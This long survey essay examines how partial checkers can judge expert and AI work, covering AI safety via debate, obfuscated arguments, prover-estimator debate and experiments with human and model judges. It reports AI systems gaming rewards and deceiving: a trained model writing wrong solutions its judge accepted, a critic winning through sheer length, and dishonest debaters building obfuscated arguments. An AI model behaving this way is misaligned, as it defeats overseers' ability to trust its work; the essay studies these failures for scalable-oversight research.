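$$P(Y \text{ agrees} \mid X \text{ believes it, and it is true}) > P(Y \text{ agrees} \mid X \text{ believes it, and it is false})$$

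David Coady objected in 2006 that even uncritical followers may have chosen their guru critically, in which case a large following is some evidence in the guru's favor. This is fair, but the following is then evidence of the guru's general reliability and adds little support for any particular claim.

Goldman thought track records might be the best source of evidence about whether to trust an expert, because a claim that only experts can assess at first can later become one that anybody can check. A novice can't follow the calculations that predict a solar eclipse, but can see whether it happens on the predicted day. After enough correct predictions, it is reasonable for the novice to believe the astronomer about things the novice will never observe.

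AI has damaged one of these sources, the quality of the writing, more than the others. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, told Live Science in 2026 that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible mathematical writers too, and would emphasise the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal", he said. Readers could once dismiss many bad proofs after a paragraph. Suppose that 80% of bad proofs were badly written, but only 20% of good ones were. If a proof had a 50% chance of being correct before anyone read it, finding it well written would have raised that chance to 80%. If AI systems write good and bad proofs equally well, the chance stays at 50%.

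This weakens Goldman's first source, especially the part meant to help people who can't judge the arguments themselves. A model that replies to every objection immediately, in the right vocabulary, looks like Goldman's better-informed expert whether or not it is right. Agreement among experts is also weaker evidence if the experts are copies of one model or models with similar training, since they may make the same mistakes. Credentials were never much use for judging an AI system. Tao also warns that AI systems given a goal will "cheat like crazy" to achieve it. This falls under Goldman's source on interests and biases, and it remains a reason for suspicion however well the argument is written.

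Of the five sources, track records remain the most useful for judging an AI model, though a new model has only a short one, and a model that succeeds on problems with checkable answers may not succeed on problems without them. In mathematics, a formal proof can make all five sources less important. Tao said that requiring AI systems to write in a formally verified language would in principle solve most of the problem of convincing but incorrect proofs.

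C. Thi Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020) examines what happens when track records aren't available. In some fields, outsiders can test expertise. Someone who knows nothing about engines can still tell whether the mechanic got the car to start. Nguyen calls a field a *cognitive island* if only experts can recognise expertise in it and it has no connection to another field where outsiders do have a test. Moral judgement and the appreciation of art are likely examples.

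Nguyen argues that a novice in such a field can make use of experts, which some philosophers had concluded was impossible. Novices usually have some ability of their own, and can look for advisers whose judgements make sense to them. But a novice whose judgement is slightly off may pick advisers who are wrong in the same direction. Those advisers then strengthen the error, which leads the novice to choose still worse advisers. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. Thinking harder does not protect the novice, because each choice can be reasonable given what the novice believes at the time.

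In his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander drew the more drastic lesson that a skilled writer could convince him of anything about ancient history, a subject he knew little about. As a young man he had read Immanuel Velikovsky's books, which rearrange ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and found them obviously correct. He then found the critics obviously correct, then the replies to the critics, and so on for several rounds.

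If so, he argued, people should ignore convincing arguments in such a field and keep the views they already had, which for most people are roughly those of mainstream experts. Bayes' rule supports this. If false arguments convince a reader as often as true ones, being convinced is no evidence that an argument is true. If true arguments convince the reader 90% of the time and false ones 80%, finding an argument convincing raises the probability that it is true only from 50% to 53%.

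The obvious objection is that people who followed this rule everywhere would never learn that the mainstream was wrong. Alexander partly accepted this. He was glad that some people take strange arguments seriously, and thought that specialists have more reason to do so because they can tell good arguments in their field from bad ones. How far to follow his advice therefore depends on how often false arguments in a given field convince the reader. Few people know how often this happens to them, but they can get some idea by reading the best case for several claims they have independent reason to think false. Hearing the other side isn't always enough, since Alexander found that each side convinced him in turn.

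## Can two opposing experts lead a partial checker to the flaw?

Scott Alexander might have done better with Velikovsky and the critics if the two sides had narrowed their dispute to one small point he could check himself. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems on contests of this kind. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information, and the winner gets the reward.

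"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. They don't discuss other considerations, such as beaches, and a debater who changes their answer to Hawaii loses. The debate follows a single line of objections until it reaches a statement that the judge can assess and neither side expects to overturn.

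The proposal rests on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may depend on the setting. It is easy to see why the claim would be true in some mathematical settings. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and since her two numbers must add up to 26, at least one is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, and she has to split that range in the same way.

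| Range that Alice splits | Her counts | True counts | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 15 and 11 | 15 and 10 | 50–99 |
| 50–99 | 6 and 5 | 6 and 4 | 75–99 |
| 75–99 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 2 | 87–99 |
| 87–99 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 93–99 |
| 93–99 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 93–95 |
| 93–95 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 93 |

Alice now has to claim that 93 is prime, and the judge sees that it is 3 × 31. Apart from that, the judge has only added pairs of small numbers. For the primes below a billion billion, the same debate would take about 60 splits.

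Irving and colleagues point out that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can settle any question in PSPACE through debate. The judge only needs to be able to assess the last step. A judge can also settle these questions by using random numbers to question a single producer, but only after someone has turned the claim into polynomials, which nobody can do for a question such as "does this study have an obvious flaw?".

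### One transcript, one challenge

Perfect play is a lot to ask. To catch Alice's lie about the primes below a billion billion, Bob has to know the true counts for huge ranges. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest side needs only a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with exponentially more. A later explanation, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, gives the simplest version:

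1. Alice writes out every step that led to her answer. Where a step calls for human judgement, she predicts what a person would say.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and decides whether it is correct. Alice wins if it is, and Bob wins if it isn't.

Suppose Alice has reviewed the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, with instructions to leave out any study whose method has clear flaws. Her transcript will contain hundreds of predictions such as "a person would find no clear flaw in this study". The judge doesn't have to go through them all, because Bob will choose the one he most expects a person to reject.

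Bob can find any wrong step by redoing Alice's work, and if every step is correct, nothing he points to will make her lose. The honest side can therefore always win, using little more computation than the task itself takes. The judge makes at most one judgement, however long the transcript is. If Bob has a 90% chance of finding a lone flaw among 1,000 steps and the judge has a 90% chance of recognising it, they will catch it 81% of the time, compared with 10% for a spot check of 100 steps.

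The protocol assumes that a person can judge every step correctly in isolation. Christiano thinks a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out, which supports this assumption, but the assumption isn't always true. In the false proof that 8,051 is prime, Bob would point to the word "therefore", and a judge who doesn't know the square-root rule couldn't tell whether that step is valid. Alice would first have to write out the rule and its proof in steps this judge could follow.

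Writing out everything can make a transcript far too long. Suppose an AI system reaches its answer in a million steps, and each would take a million smaller steps to explain to a person, so the full transcript has a trillion steps. Alice could instead write down only her own million steps and then expand just the one Bob picks, for a total of two million, but this works only if Bob can tell which step is wrong before she has expanded any of them.

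### When nobody can say where the flaw is

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that two opposing experts often can't lead a partial checker to the flaw. In their tests with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often produce what they called an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

Their illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from the same public list as RSA-250. Fast tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater who claims it is prime picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these two claims must be false. The honest debater knows this but may be unable to say which one.

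The honest debater can pick out a false half the first time. RSA-2048 is the product of two primes, one below its square root and one above, so whichever half contains the square root also contains a factor. But the dishonest debater can then split that half in two, and the rule no longer helps. Someone who could pick a false half every time would factor the number after about 2,000 halvings.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this particular argument to fool anyone. The honest debater could explain that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime, so being unable to name a factor is not evidence that none exists. They were more worried about arguments that look ordinary. An obfuscated argument has only a few flawed steps among too many to search, so the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

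A dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument that depends on all its steps. In both cases the judge hears one side say that a flaw is unlikely and the other say that there is probably one somewhere. If the judge checks a few steps, they will all be right in the correct argument and almost certainly all right in the flawed one. Being able to recognise the flaw doesn't help the judge, because nobody can point to it.

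### The physics debates

The debates were about physics problems, such as how an iceberg floats or what happens to a ball on a string. The first judges were online workers, who often paid little attention or reasoned badly. Barnes and Christiano replaced them with people who had correctly answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test but got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

At first, dishonest debaters relied on familiar tricks, such as dodging questions or using a word in two senses. New rules dealt with many of these. For example, when a debater asked what an earlier statement had meant, the question went to a teammate of the person who made it, who had seen the debate only up to that statement. This made it risky to leave a statement ambiguous and choose a convenient meaning later.

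The rules didn't stop obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they had been studying, and the judge couldn't tell it from an honest argument. The honest arguments were long too. They laid out two as trees of smaller questions, and with much of each tree still missing, one already had more than 20 questions and the other about 30. In one tree, the largest disagreement about any final question was between roughly 100% and 96%. A judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of an answer to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

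If a conclusion depends on 30 independent claims all being true, a debater who gives each claim a 96% chance of being true gives the conclusion only a 29% chance. But a judge who examines just one of the claims has to decide whether its chance of being true is 100% or 96%.

These debates are evidence that the problem comes up readily when skilled people try to win, but they don't show how often it would come up elsewhere. Barnes and Christiano gave no accuracy figures for the judges, and Barnes said in the discussion below the report that they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

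### What debaters with limited computing power can support

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate would let a judge rely on arguments far too long for anyone to write out, provided a person could understand each step. They came to think this was too optimistic. Telling an honest argument from an obfuscated one requires someone to check enough steps to find a single flaw if there is one, and debaters with the computing power to do that could write out the whole argument and search it.

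They expressed this using a complexity class called *MA*, after Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, sends Arthur one message containing a witness. Arthur checks it in polynomial time, may flip coins, and must have only a small chance of reaching the wrong verdict. MA is therefore NP with a checker who can use random tests, and many complexity theorists suspect that the two classes are equal. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, whereas debaters with unlimited power could support anything in PSPACE.

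The limit applies to arguments that a single flaw can overturn. The judge can trust a much longer argument if it would take many flaws to overturn it, since a spot check would probably find one of them.

Barnes and Christiano thought that many important decisions lack arguments that are either short enough or robust enough. An expert can be justified in being 90% confident of an answer without being able to write, in any reasonable time, an argument a layperson could check step by step. For example, a physicist who has solved hundreds of similar problems may sense that one approach will work. If an opponent breaks the problem into unfamiliar pieces, that experience may not help the physicist find the flawed one.

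### Betting on the doubts

The honest debater in these cases still knows that the argument is wrong somewhere. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2025) introduces a protocol that uses this knowledge. Alice, the "prover", still makes the argument, but Bob, the "estimator", now only has to say how likely each part is to be true, instead of finding the flaw.

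1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice's chance of a small starting reward equals the probability that Bob gave to her answer.
2. Alice splits the claim under discussion into a few sub-claims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice bets that Bob's earlier probability for the main claim was too high or too low, or declines to bet. She gains if Bob's new probabilities imply a figure on the side she chose, and loses if they imply one on the other side. The size of the gain or loss is the gap between the two figures.
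5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and they repeat the process with that as the main claim. The stakes rise with every round.
6. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, which settles the final bet.

Whatever Alice wins, Bob loses. Suppose she supports a false claim with 12 sub-claims, all of which must be true for her argument to hold. Exactly one is false, but neither of them knows which. Bob says that the main claim is false and that each sub-claim has an 11 in 12 chance of being true. His figures are consistent, so Alice can't win anything by comparing them. If she picks a sub-claim at random and bets that 11/12 is too low, she gains 1/12 eleven times out of twelve and loses 11/12 once, which averages to zero. Betting that it is too high also averages to zero, so Bob can reject the main claim without finding the false sub-claim and still lose nothing on average.

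If Alice did know which sub-claim was false, she could gain by betting against Bob's estimate of 11/12. The protocol therefore requires Bob to know roughly what Alice knows, for example because they are copies of the same model. Irving confirmed this in reply to a reader's comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the method. If Alice is a much stronger model, she may be able to use arguments that Bob can't counter.

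Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who can keep her from gaining by lying, with a limited amount of extra computation. That limit grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims in each round, a factor of about 69 billion for 12 sub-claims. Their method for constructing Bob also can't be run in practice, because it requires knowing the true answers. The proof therefore shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not whether training would produce one.

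### Why the argument has to be stable

An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors about the sub-claims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. To be precise, suppose that the answer to each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, and that these errors may be related in any way. The argument is ρ-stable if

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

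Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that most of the 12 do. Her claim is false only if at least two of the eight are wrong. That can be certain only if the eight have, on average, at least a one in four chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. A proof with 12 steps fails if one step is wrong. If the errors never coincide, the proof is certain to fail even when each step has only a one in twelve chance of being wrong, so ρ is 12.

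Suppose instead that Alice's 12-step proof is correct and Bob is dishonest. He says that the conclusion is false and that each step has an 11 in 12 chance of being correct. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only slightly wrong about each step, so Alice can win very little by betting on any of them. An honest Bob gave the same numbers against the obfuscated argument, so the protocol can't distinguish the two cases and rejects both arguments.

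Rejecting both reduces completeness but not soundness. Bob can't use the trick against the claim about the drug. To deny that most of the studies support it, he would have to be wrong by at least 25 percentage points about one of them, and Alice could win a substantial bet on that study.

Stability also affects how much training the method needs. Ignoring constant factors, an argument with five levels of sub-claims needs about 4⁵, or 1,024, debates to produce a useful signal when ρ is 4, and about 12⁵, or roughly 250,000, when ρ is 12.

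The earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities (how likely a sub-claim is, given the answers to others) when it should have used the overall probability of each sub-claim. This mistake made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who weren't on the original paper found the error, fixed it and became co-authors of the 2026 version.

### Does this solve the problem that Barnes found?

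Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should change people's minds much about how serious obfuscated arguments are. In comments under Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, she wrote that the protocol didn't solve the examples from 2020. A judge could avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the difficulty was accepting the honest ones that look the same. The stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including ordinary proofs.

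Irving agreed with her. He said the experiments since 2020 had mostly been too weak to detect the problem, and that he hoped to see more debates with human participants and datasets designed to test for it. Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, questioned how little weight Barnes gave the result. He suggested most people who knew about obfuscated arguments hadn't realised that the problem affected only completeness. Barnes answered that she had always seen it that way.

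Barnes seems to be right that, for a partial checker, the protocol is a more sophisticated way of sending unclear work back. It helps only if Alice can find a stable argument to replace the one she had. Brown-Cohen and Irving argue that she can if enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. The judge then has to know that the evidence is independent, which may be hard for someone who doesn't understand the subject. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking for a Lean proof of mathematical sub-claims and reserving the bets for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

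The first attempt to train models on the protocol failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) had two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model debate reading-comprehension questions, with larger models as the judge. The debaters exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play instead of learning to argue truthfully. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between what the game rewards and what this kind of training can learn. They may be right, but the model was tiny, and before training it sometimes failed even to state a valid probability, so the result is weak evidence about what a capable model would do.

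### Human judges

Most experiments have been simpler than either protocol. The judge reads a short debate and picks a side. Researchers usually compare this with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer, right or wrong, and the judge may ask questions.

The early results depended on what the judge could see. In the first experiment, by Irving and colleagues, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. When debaters chose the pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. In 2023 and 2024, several teams hid a text from the judge and let the debaters quote from it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges in experiments from those years did better with debate than with an adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. When the judges could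 read the text, the advantage shrank. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, take this as a sign that part of the benefit came from the debaters finding evidence, not from the judges checking it better. Help with finding evidence is still useful to a checker who lacks time, but not to one who has all the evidence and can't follow it.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) hid no information from participants. They collected 507 judgements from people recruited online, on ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants began with a mistaken general belief about the subject. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued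 both sides in three short turns each, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

Debate did help these judges, but their 57.6% accuracy isn't far above the 50% they would get by guessing, and they had more room to improve than the consultancy group because they started lower. Accuracy improved more when Carro and colleagues grouped the judgements and counted them as votes weighted by confidence, rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate with other judges didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

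Style can also sway a judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. Both sides had to keep to the facts, but in most debates one side used a rhetorical device, such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. This moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The effect of a typical debater's style may be smaller, because the researchers kept only debates in which the device had changed the verdict of at least one AI model.

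The judges in both studies had to weigh a whole exchange rather than rule on a single disputed step, so the results don't show how well people would do at the narrower task in the theory. Jargon and length plausibly matter less when a judge only has to decide whether 93 is prime.

### Model judges

The experiments by Elasky and colleagues come closer to a transcript with one challenge. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem. The same model, in the role of critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers tested five pairs of models and compared the results with consultancy, in which the solver defended its answer with no critic involved.

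The critic helped in three of the five pairs, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. For example, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the debater, the critic raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 15.7 points. Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference.

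Debate helped only in the pairs where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's objection instead of just summarising it. With only five pairs, this is no more than a reasonable hypothesis, but it fits the theory, since a challenge is useful only if it points to a real flaw and the judge looks there. Further rounds of rebuttal made no difference. A later version, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds mathematics problems and concludes that the judge has to be above some minimum level of ability.

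Other results with model judges are mixed. In the study by Carro and colleagues, reading the debates raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. Judges may do better when the experts try to resolve their disagreement instead of trying to win. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested this with two strong models, and weak judges were more accurate than with debate in 10 of 12 conditions.

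### Training models to debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but a judge that is reliable in one debate may be fooled by a debater that has practised on it thousands of times. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that never saw the correct answers.

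When the model only had to persuade the judge, it soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the same model also played a critic that tried to persuade the judge the solution was wrong, the judge stayed about as reliable as before, and the model kept most of what it had learned. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key. With the critic, accuracy also didn't collapse after its peak, which matters more than the difference in peak accuracy because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

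This worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited how much the critic could write. In early trials without a limit, its critiques kept getting longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long critiques whether or not they were right. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle flaw. Because every problem had a known answer, Kenton and colleagues could see that the critic was winning unfairly. Without known answers, as in a debate about legal opinions, they might have mistaken it for a very good critic.

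## Why is checking harder when no formal test of correctness exists?

Kenton and colleagues had an answer key for their mathematics problems, but nobody has one for an essay, a business plan, a forecast, a research proposal or a philosophical argument. The lack of an answer key doesn't by itself make such work hard to judge. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call a task *crisp* if it has clear criteria for success and *fuzzy* if it doesn't, and point out that people do some fuzzy tasks easily. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, though few could write down a rule for it. Bowkis and colleagues worry instead about fuzzy work that people systematically misjudge.

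Work with no formal test of correctness can be hard to check for at least four reasons: readers may disagree about what counts as good, the evidence may come too late, the important qualities may be hidden, or false claims may be too easy to make. A single piece of work can have all four problems.

### Readers who want different things

In 1961 Paul Diederich, John French and Sydell Carlton published *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, in which 53 readers from several professions sorted 300 student essays into nine grades. Every essay got at least five different grades, and 101 got all nine. Some of this disagreement was surely due to carelessness, but the readers also fell into groups that cared about different things, such as ideas, organisation or grammar, and more careful reading wouldn't make those groups agree.

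A philosopher can set out an argument so clearly that any logic student can confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises. But nobody can test a premise such as "it is always wrong to use a person merely as a means" the way they can check a calculation like 83 × 97. Two readers can therefore both check the logic correctly and still disagree about the conclusion. One may reject the premise because the conclusion seems absurd, while the other accepts the conclusion because the premise seems obvious.

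### Evidence that comes too late

Sometimes everyone agrees on the standard but nobody can apply it yet. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a new diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes seconds to propose but would take years to test on a general population.

The test would also be expensive. Suppose the diet cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.9%, a large benefit for something so simple. A one-year trial would need about 150,000 people on the diet and another 150,000 off it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

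Research proposals are a milder case, because somebody can carry them out in months. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each spend around 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, which either another researcher or an AI model had written. Reviewers had rated the AI's ideas highly on paper, but after they saw the finished projects, their scores for the AI's ideas fell much further than their scores for the human ones. Anyone choosing ideas by reading them would have picked the wrong ones fairly often.

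### Qualities the buyer doesn't see

John Wentworth's 2024 post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, about where he and Paul Christiano disagree, uses his household purchases as its main example of failed checking. They include a keyboard, a water bottle, flip-flops and a refrigerator. He expects that if he researched one of them in depth, he would usually find a flaw that he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Since buyers don't notice such flaws, manufacturers have little reason to remove them.

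One reader objected that anyone can tell that a water bottle is watertight without being able to make one. Wentworth agreed that some properties are easy to verify, but said that they usually don't include everything the buyer cares about. For example, a desk and screen can hold someone's neck at a slightly awkward angle. The person adjusts without thinking, their neck hurts hours later, and it takes some investigation to trace the pain to the desk and screen. Trying out the desk in the shop wouldn't reveal the problem.

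Outsourced code is also hard to check. When a contractor delivers a large piece of a program, the customer can see that the buttons work but will find it much harder to confirm that there are no security holes, because that requires showing that something doesn't exist. Wentworth adds that specifying what the customer wants precisely enough for a program to check it can take as much work as writing the code.

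In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished qualities that a buyer can judge before buying, such as the style of a dress, from those that show up only in use, such as the taste of tinned tuna. Three years later Michael Darby and Edi Karni added *credence goods*, whose quality the buyer can't judge even after use. Their example was the removal of an appendix. The patient recovers and feels the same whether or not the appendix was diseased, and so never finds out if the operation was necessary.

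Much expert advice is a credence good, meaning that buyers can't reliably judge its quality even after using it. A company that follows its lawyer's advice and never gets sued can't tell whether the advice prevented a lawsuit or nobody would have sued anyway. This also weakens the case for relying on repeated dealings to keep producers honest. A check that catches fraud 30% of the time will expose most producers who cheat on ten jobs, but a surgeon who performs unnecessary operations on ten patients may receive no complaints.

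### Claims that cost nothing to make

For some claims the standard is clear and the evidence is available, but looking up the evidence takes too long. In 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini remarked that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. Wei's essay cites this remark, now called Brandolini's law, to explain why fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing one.

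The "law" is a quip rather than a measurement, and the ratio varies a great deal. It is roughly true because a careless writer can skip finding out whether a claim is true, but the checker can't. If an essay makes 30 unsupported claims that each take ten minutes to look up, checking them takes five hours, while writing the essay may have taken half an hour.

Unlike an essay, a factorization is easier to check than to produce, because the producer supplies the factors and the checker only has to multiply them. Someone who checks essays can get back part of this advantage by asking for a source and page number for each claim and ignoring claims that come without them. The writer then has to do the searching. But ignoring a claim doesn't refute it, and if the essay is already in circulation, other readers may believe the claim in the meantime.

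Honest producers can also overwhelm a checker. Suppose a laboratory can test hypotheses as fast as it thinks of them. If AI then makes the thinking ten times as fast but the testing only twice as fast, four-fifths of the new hypotheses will go untested, however sensible they are.

### The tasks that AI can practise

Wei's essay lists five conditions that make a task easy to train AI on:

1. Everyone agrees which solutions are good.
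2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can be checked at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. Solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed.

Grading an essay fails the first condition, testing a diet fails the second, and a quick look at a desk fails the fourth. Finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1 meets all five. A program can try millions of arrangements, measure each one, and keep improving the best.

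Wei concludes from this that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify, which he calls the verifier's law. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify, and that within a few years it will solve problems that meet all five conditions.

The prediction has done well in mathematics, where Lean can check whether an AI system's proof works. Wei's own evidence is weaker than it looks because it includes few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. He notes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks and that nearly all the popular ones meet the first four conditions, but he also says that a benchmark that failed those conditions would struggle to become popular.

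The law is compatible with AI becoming good at tasks that are hard to check. Models write fluent essays, although nobody can mark an essay objectively in a few seconds. They may also write sound plans and good philosophy, but someone who understands only part of the work will have trouble finding out whether they have.

### Is research easier to judge than to do?

The question matters most for research on AI alignment, because several AI companies hope to hand much of it to AI systems and have people check the results. Jan Leike, who then led this research at OpenAI, defended the plan in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), arguing that evaluating work is easier than producing it in most fields, including alignment research. People can compare two smartphones, for example, without being able to build either.

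In an online exchange with Wentworth and others, Leike said he doubted that people on their own could learn to reject every bad alignment proposal. He hoped that people with AI assistants pointing out flaws could evaluate proposals better than they could write them. He added that if evaluating proposals isn't easier than producing them, people are in trouble even without AI, because anyone who found a good solution would struggle to convince others.

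Wentworth replied with a counting argument about all the possible ten-page documents that a given reader would accept as a good alignment proposal. Only a minuscule share of them would be good, because a good proposal has to meet a further complicated requirement besides convincing the reader. A search for convincing documents would therefore almost always find a bad one.

Christiano answered that the same argument would also count against proposals by human authors, and that it gives the same result for any imperfect reader, however skilled. He took this as a sign that the argument leaves out what matters. Wentworth replied that human authors can observe their own reasoning, so they have grounds to trust the process and not just the document.

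Christiano's argument is the stronger one. The chance that a convincing document is correct depends on how often real producers write correct and incorrect ones, since nobody picks documents at random from the set of convincing ones. A careful physicist writes correct papers far more often than a count of possible papers would suggest. But the counting argument describes fairly well a system trained only on whether readers approve. Christiano thought that fooling people is obviously easier than doing good work when they evaluate it briefly, but he expected this to reverse quickly when they take longer and have well-informed critics to help.

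Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has worked on cryptography, questioned Christiano's claim that recognising a good encryption system is clearly easier than inventing one. He asked how much of the work behind AES, the most widely used cipher, had gone into designing it and how much into learning what a good cipher has to withstand. He guessed that design was only about a tenth. If so, most of the work went into learning how to check a cipher. People still can't prove that AES is secure.

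Christiano and Dai seem to be counting different work. Once cryptographers know the main kinds of attack, testing a new cipher against them is easier than inventing a good cipher, as Christiano says. Dai also counts the decades it took to discover those attacks. In a young field such as alignment, people still have most of that work to do. Dai thought that philosophy, where people have been finding flaws in one another's arguments for much longer, might be a closer comparison than cryptography.

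Another reply to Wentworth's post distinguishes the claim that checking is easier than producing from the claim that checking is easy. A refrigerator with hidden faults refutes only the second claim, unless designing a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing the faults. This correction is fair, but it doesn't much help someone who has to decide whether to accept the work. That person needs checking to be easy enough to do, even if producing the work would have been harder.

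Wentworth thinks checking is often impossible without a formal test. He imagines an AI system that gives him a formal proof that a certain refrigerator is best for him by his own long-term values. He couldn't accept the proof because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether it describes them correctly. Another participant pointed out that complexity theory doesn't apply here, because the shopper has plenty of computing power but no definition of the problem.

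Bowkis and colleagues add that good science doesn't depend on individual scientists judging well. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether. Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 corrected the mistake, which had done little harm. But someone who wrongly concludes that a very powerful AI system is safe may release it, and the correction may come too late.

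A safety assessment can be hard to check even if every individual study is right, because it has to combine many results that often share assumptions. Like readers who all miss the same flaw, five tests that rely on one mistaken assumption may be little better than one. Their reports may look just like those of five independent tests, so somebody has to judge whether the tests are independent.

### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

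In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well people and models judge AI safety proposals. They had Anthropic's Claude write 135 proposals and asked ten safety researchers to score them, with four reading each one.

At first the researchers hardly agreed. When one preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher had the same preference only 53% of the time, and coin flips would have given 50%. If every pair had a right answer, and each researcher found it independently with probability *p*, they would agree with probability

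$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

For this to equal 53%, *p* must be about 62%. So even if right answers existed, the researchers' first impressions would have been not much better than guesses.

The researchers then discussed their scores in pairs, and Baig and colleagues sorted the reasons for disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. Talking can fix both problems. In another 23% they had different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work in new settings, which only an experiment could settle. In 21% they disagreed about how much weight to give importance, feasibility and novelty, which experiments can't resolve.

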